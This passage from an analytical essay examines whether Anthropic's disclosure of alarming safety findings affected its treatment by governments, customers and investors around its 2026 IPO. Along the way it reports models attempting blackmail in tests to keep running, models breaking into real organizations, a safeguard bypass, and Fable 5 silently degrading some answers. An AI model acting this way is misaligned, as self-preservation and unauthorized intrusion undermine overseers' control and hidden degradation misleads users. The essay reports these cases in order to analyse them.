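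Anthropic's warnings were probably part of why officials cared about a bypass, and Amazon's report prompted them to act that week. If Kessler is right that the government evaluated the model independently, it might have acted without the warnings. In a June 18 letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for the factual basis and technical evaluations behind the order. Those documents would be better evidence of why the government acted than the officials' public statements.

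### Officials who didn't believe a reassurance

On June 12 Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow. By the logic of the table, a record of publishing bad news should have been most useful then, but it didn't help. Administration officials thought he wasn't taking them seriously, and Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Anthropic later found that the eight other models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a small, older Claude model, could all write the same demonstration code. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested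 the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials had some reason to be skeptical. Any company wants to keep a new product on sale, and Anthropic's June 12 statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. That statement left out the exploit demonstration, which the June 30 post mentioned. Later that summer, the company's account of its hacking incidents similarly became less flattering.

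Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government may have mattered as much as the evidence. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, and one said that everybody considered it a "bad actor". According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth celebrated the restrictions by recalling that he had thrown the company out of the Pentagon, and wrote that "every passing day" proved him right. Sacks denied that the restrictions were connected to the earlier disputes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the February designation was leading some people to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic.

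Sacks also accused the company of hypocrisy, arguing that a self-described safety-first lab had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety (as paraphrased in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A developer without a reputation for putting safety first couldn't have faced this accusation.

### Whether silence would have protected Anthropic

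*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic invited government scrutiny by "loudly flagging" Mythos's hacking skills, and that the government then penalized the company for capabilities competitors' models also had. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level Mythos had set.

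If that official was right, the model's ability led to the restrictions, and staying quiet would have helped only if the government hadn't noticed that ability. The government seems unlikely to have missed it, since its evaluators had tested Fable 5's safeguards and the companies using Mythos could see what the model did. Silence in April would have spared Anthropic the cyberweapon quotation and perhaps some of the suspicion, but the company would then have been hiding a dangerous ability from the agencies testing its models. The ability would likely have come to light anyway, and the government would have been much angrier.

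On the day that Commerce partly relaxed the order, another developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of trusted partners. The comparison is rough, but officials limited that release with a request instead of an order. Anthropic had also cooperated beforehand. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June 9 release several times and that nobody had objected.

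Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI labs from being transparent with the government in future. But the pressure on labs to be open is at least as strong. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the June 2 order. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement.

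Anthropic also promised to notify officials about significant jailbreaks and to give them its threat reports before publication. Developers can meet demands like these in private. Official pressure might therefore lead a company to tell the government more and the public less, if it wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in June.

### Different reactions from different officials

In the June dispute, the Commerce Department's export bureau restricted the models, while CAISI, another part of the department, tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of them. The officials who worked most closely with the evidence seem to have been the most favorable to the company, although the public learned CAISI's opinion from Anthropic itself.

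Congress was friendlier than the White House. Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation at the July hearing but questioned whether the government had the authority to make the next frontier lab come forward. He was praising openness with the government, though, and lawmakers were much less pleased in August, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations. Apart from their later letters and the FTC, Senate and Australian inquiries, which arose mostly from hacking incidents or earlier causes, legislators criticized little of what the company published.

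After the shutdown, politicians in Europe complained about their dependence on American suppliers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, thought Britain's approach to regulation put too much weight on safety. In Nolan's June account, none of them blamed Anthropic for describing its model as dangerous.

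Singapore's government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on safe and responsible adoption of AI. The company opened an office there at the same time, so the government had a commercial reason to welcome it. Agreements like this show that a reputation for disclosing alarming findings doesn't drive every government away, but they don't show that it attracts governments.

The government did move toward one position that Anthropic had argued for. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) recounts that earlier in June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block or reverse a release. Within days the government used such a power on his company. Anthropic answered that it still wanted the government to have this power, but under a statute and "grounded in technical facts".

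### The warning in the prospectus

In its prospectus for a stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site that summarized Politico's report, this could include investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions affecting employees. Anthropic added that its executives' positions, values and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators.

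The prospectus lists the February order, the Pentagon's designation and the June restrictions as examples of official action that could hurt the business. Reuters noted in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* that such warnings are routine and that SpaceX had included one about its own government relations. It considered Anthropic's warning broader because the company expected official attitudes to spread to its customers and partners.

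A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors can sue over one it omits. So the passage is poor evidence of how likely the backlash is. It is better evidence that Anthropic expects the backlash to come from its public positions on safety and regulation. A system card can contribute to those positions, as Clark's essay did, but a developer could publish the same card and stay out of politics.

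Anthropic was also fairly guarded about danger in its S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, apparently to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic, the most outspoken developer, became quieter about danger when it sought investors than it had when it faced hostile officials.

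Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of the commercial damage from government hostility would have to come through other customers. This happened in June, when an order about foreigners led to everyone losing access to Fable 5.

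## Whether disclosure attracts or repels enterprise customers and investors

If publishing alarming findings helps Anthropic commercially, it must do so mainly with businesses, since governments buy so little from the company. Dario Amodei has argued that safety attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown about eightfold, which fits his argument. But the same growth would be expected if companies buy Claude because it writes good code and never read its system cards.

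### Safety in the prospectus

The October prospectus is part of Anthropic's S-1, which a company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. A company has to both promote itself and warn of its risks in an S-1, and Anthropic discussed safety in doing both. It described itself as a "deeply values-driven organization" founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. It also courts business customers by stressing its safety-mindedness, according to the Associated Press. In the risk section, it warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could bring more safety incidents and "reputational harm".

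A company that customers chose for its safety plausibly has more to lose when it looks unsafe, so a reputation for safety can increase both the benefit of candor and the harm from each bad finding. Anthropic can't fully protect that reputation through its own conduct because, as it told investors, a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the risk section at about 30% of the text. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risks, the first being that Anthropic's models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in misaligned ways. The filing also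 warns that a model might try blackmail to keep itself running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Opus 4 card had reported that behavior seventeen months earlier.

The length of a company's list of risks is a poor measure of its candor. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of those Anthropic lists, such as losing key staff or local opposition to data centers, have nothing to do with dangerous models.

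Critics still used the warnings against the company. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) contrasted the company's stated purpose, which appears 42 times in the filing, with its admission that it might not achieve it. He accused Anthropic of playing with fire to make its billions. Chakravorti complained that the company had accounted for the harm AI could do to its shareholders but not to everyone else.

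### Revenue before and after the disclosures

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* and Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, report the revenue in the filing. Subtracting each cumulative total for 2025 from the next gives that year's quarterly revenue.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | |
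| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.04 | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, up 1,206%.

In May 2025, news outlets reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic earned more revenue in the following quarter than in the first half of that year. If the story drove customers away, new business more than made up for the loss. But Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day it published the system card disclosing the blackmail, so that quarter's revenue also reflects demand for a better model.

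Revenue grew fastest in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned about Mythos that April, and in June the export restrictions took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations. Added revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. These figures could be used selectively to argue either that disclosure hurt growth or that it helped.

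There are more ordinary explanations for the slowdown. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had been weak for a while compared with their rivals. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable's data retention rules put people off. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He did not list the hacking disclosures as a cause.

The rapid growth also has ordinary explanations. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a key driver. Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, was about 900% in September 2026. Customers who leave normally count as zero, so the figure is decent evidence that no large exodus followed the disclosures.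 It is much weaker evidence that the disclosures made anyone stay, since a company that gives its programmers a coding agent will spend more whatever it thinks of the disclosures.

A shortage of computing power can also hide the effect of disclosure on revenue. Anthropic warned investors that without enough computing power it might be unable to serve its customers adequately. When a company is selling nearly all its capacity, a customer who leaves over a disclosure frees up capacity for another, so revenue doesn't fall.

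Even without that problem, a fairly large effect would be hard to see. If the hacking disclosures cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter sales, or about $850 million, they would have reduced the rise in sales from roughly $6.2 billion to $5.4 billion. Nobody outside the company could tell that loss apart from the effect of an unpopular model or a slow August. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These probably included rival labs that train their models on Claude's answers, and presumably they weren't attracted by the safety reports.

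### Why companies choose a supplier

Better evidence would come from buyers who explain their decisions. Public examples of a named company choosing or rejecting a developer because of a system card are hard to find. Ben Hyak's refusal to give Opus 4 access to his computer is similar, but he was reacting to the controversy over Bowman's post.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic passed its main rival, OpenAI, in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software. Ramp sees actual payments, which makes its data more reliable than a survey of intentions, though its clients may not be typical. Anthropic's lead eleven months after the blackmail story suggests that the story did not ruin it with businesses, but spending data don't show why companies chose it.

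The worries that buyers expressed in the Axios article were about cost. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the appliance company Mill, called the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". A buyer worried about cost could still treat safety as a minimum requirement that all the leading developers meet. If so, another alarming finding would seldom change which developer the buyer chooses.

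Anthropic's account of how it wins business customers suggests that headlines could also affect enterprise sales through individual users. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the S-1's description of these users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", people who try Claude on their own and then press their employers to adopt it. They are the most likely to have seen a viral post about Claude reporting its users to the police, and much less likely than a corporate security team to check the system card. An employee who was put off in 2025 would never have recommended Claude at work, and this would not appear in any procurement record.

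Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Both have engineers who can test a model themselves, and both are important enough to get answers Anthropic doesn't publish. A developer that depends on a few such customers could get much of the commercial benefit of candor by telling them about alarming findings privately.

### What the founders complained about

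In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that startup founders, software executives and researchers had begun to distrust Anthropic. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, is probably the most detailed account of unhappy business customers, and very little of their unhappiness came from published findings.

Software companies' main complaint was that Anthropic was competing with them. In April, it released Claude Design, which some saw as a direct rival to the products of its partner Figma. Shortly afterwards, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, told an audience that Anthropic hadn't been "consistently candid in their communications", echoing the phrase OpenAI's board used when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at Notion, thought some companies might have been "overly trusting". Anthropic had by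 then published more unflattering material about its models than any rival, but this evidently didn't persuade software companies that it would be open about its product plans.

Researchers were angry about restrictions in Fable 5, which at launch gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about AI development without notifying users. The system card had disclosed new safeguards, but users couldn't tell when their own answers had been degraded. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguards visible, though it continued to refuse flagged requests. A short on-screen notice might have prevented some of the anger.

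Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, came closest to complaining about disclosure. He said that Anthropic's statements about risk "create a scare in the general public" and give the company leverage to get the regulation it wants, though he also said that Anthropic makes fantastic products. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended the company's fears about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

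Many of the founders turned to Chinese open models because they were cheaper and their makers seemed less likely to compete with them. DeepSeek is one of the best-known developers of such models, and its R1 had usually resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 comparison. The founders who switched were evidently not ranking suppliers by that kind of result.

### The rule about keeping customers' data

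The data-retention dispute shows how enterprise customers respond to a policy they strongly dislike. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days to help it detect cyberattacks. Many companies, especially those with sensitive data, expect suppliers to keep none of it. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

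Anthropic's competitors did not adopt the same policy. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and within a month Anthropic said it was working on a compromise. Anthropic released an early version in November, after developing it with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data occasionally and alerts the customer to anything suspicious. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't read the data.

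Customers got a safety measure changed in about five months because it directly burdened them and a rival offered an alternative. An alarming system card doesn't affect a customer unless the behavior it describes turns up in the customer's own work. This is a good reason to expect businesses to penalize disclosure only slightly, at least compared with how they penalize inconvenient safeguards.

Anthropic's frankness about the rule didn't make customers more willing to accept it. But the company had correctly warned them and its future investors about what would probably go wrong.

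### What a listed company must disclose

When a developer sells shares to the public, buyers can sue it under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep it from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The law gives listed companies some room to stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that shareholders can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. This matters for AI developers because they talk about safety so much. A company that assures investors its models are well controlled while holding a contrary test result is in a much worse legal position than one that never raised the subject.

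Alphabet, Google's parent company, offers a close precedent. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators, and the company kept quiet until The Wall Street Journal reported the flaw in October. Shareholders sued, partly because Alphabet had stated in its quarterly reports during those months that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

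Anthropic's first risk factor avoids the mistake of presenting misbehavior as only a possibility, since it discloses to investors that its models have misbehaved as well as that they might. The threat of lawsuits over that mistake raises K, the break-even rule's term for the loss a developer suffers if caught, but perhaps not by much, since Alphabet's settlement amounted to less than two days of its 2023 profit.

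The law also does little to make companies disclose the findings that this debate is mostly about. A high blackmail rate in a contrived test probably isn't material to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, whereas a break-in that leads to lawsuits or a government ban could be. Even when a risk is material, a company can satisfy the law with a general warning that omits how often the behavior occurs. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's entry into three firms for seven weeks, even though its parent, Alphabet, was a listed company.

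Lawyers will also see dangers in openness. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are already suing the company, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A published warning does help the company against shareholders, at least, because they can't claim they weren't told of the risk.

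An AI developer may say less while it is going public. When a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about its filing, the company declined to comment, citing quiet-period rules that restrict what companies can say during a share offering.

### How investors treated the warnings

Anthropic's 93 pages of disclosed risks evidently did not deter buyers from its share offering. On November 18 it priced the shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. It had increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed 17% above the offer price.

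Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price for the first time on November 24, at $81.91, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported. Analysts blamed a general selloff in AI stocks and the way the company had sized and allocated the offering. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also cited high valuations, the cost of data centers, possible insider selling and competition from cheaper open-weight models. None of the explanations in either article concerned blackmail, the hacking incidents or human extinction.

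The share price can't show how investors would react to a new alarming finding, because nearly everything frightening in the S-1 was already public and buyers had taken it into account before the filing. A better test will come when Anthropic publishes a surprising result while its shares are trading, because analysts can then compare the change in price with the rest of the market. Even then, most system cards accompany a new model, so investors will usually be reacting to the model as well.

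Investors also have a reason to ignore the worst warnings, since nobody can profit from pricing in human extinction. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. A smaller disaster that brought lawsuits or another government shutdown would affect the shares, so investors have far more reason to read the parts of the filing about those risks.

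Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to publish less would struggle to make it do so. The seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who dislike that policy can sell their shares, but this would matter to Anthropic mainly if it needed to raise money again. It may well need to, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, against commitments of roughly $895 billion for computing power and other purchases.
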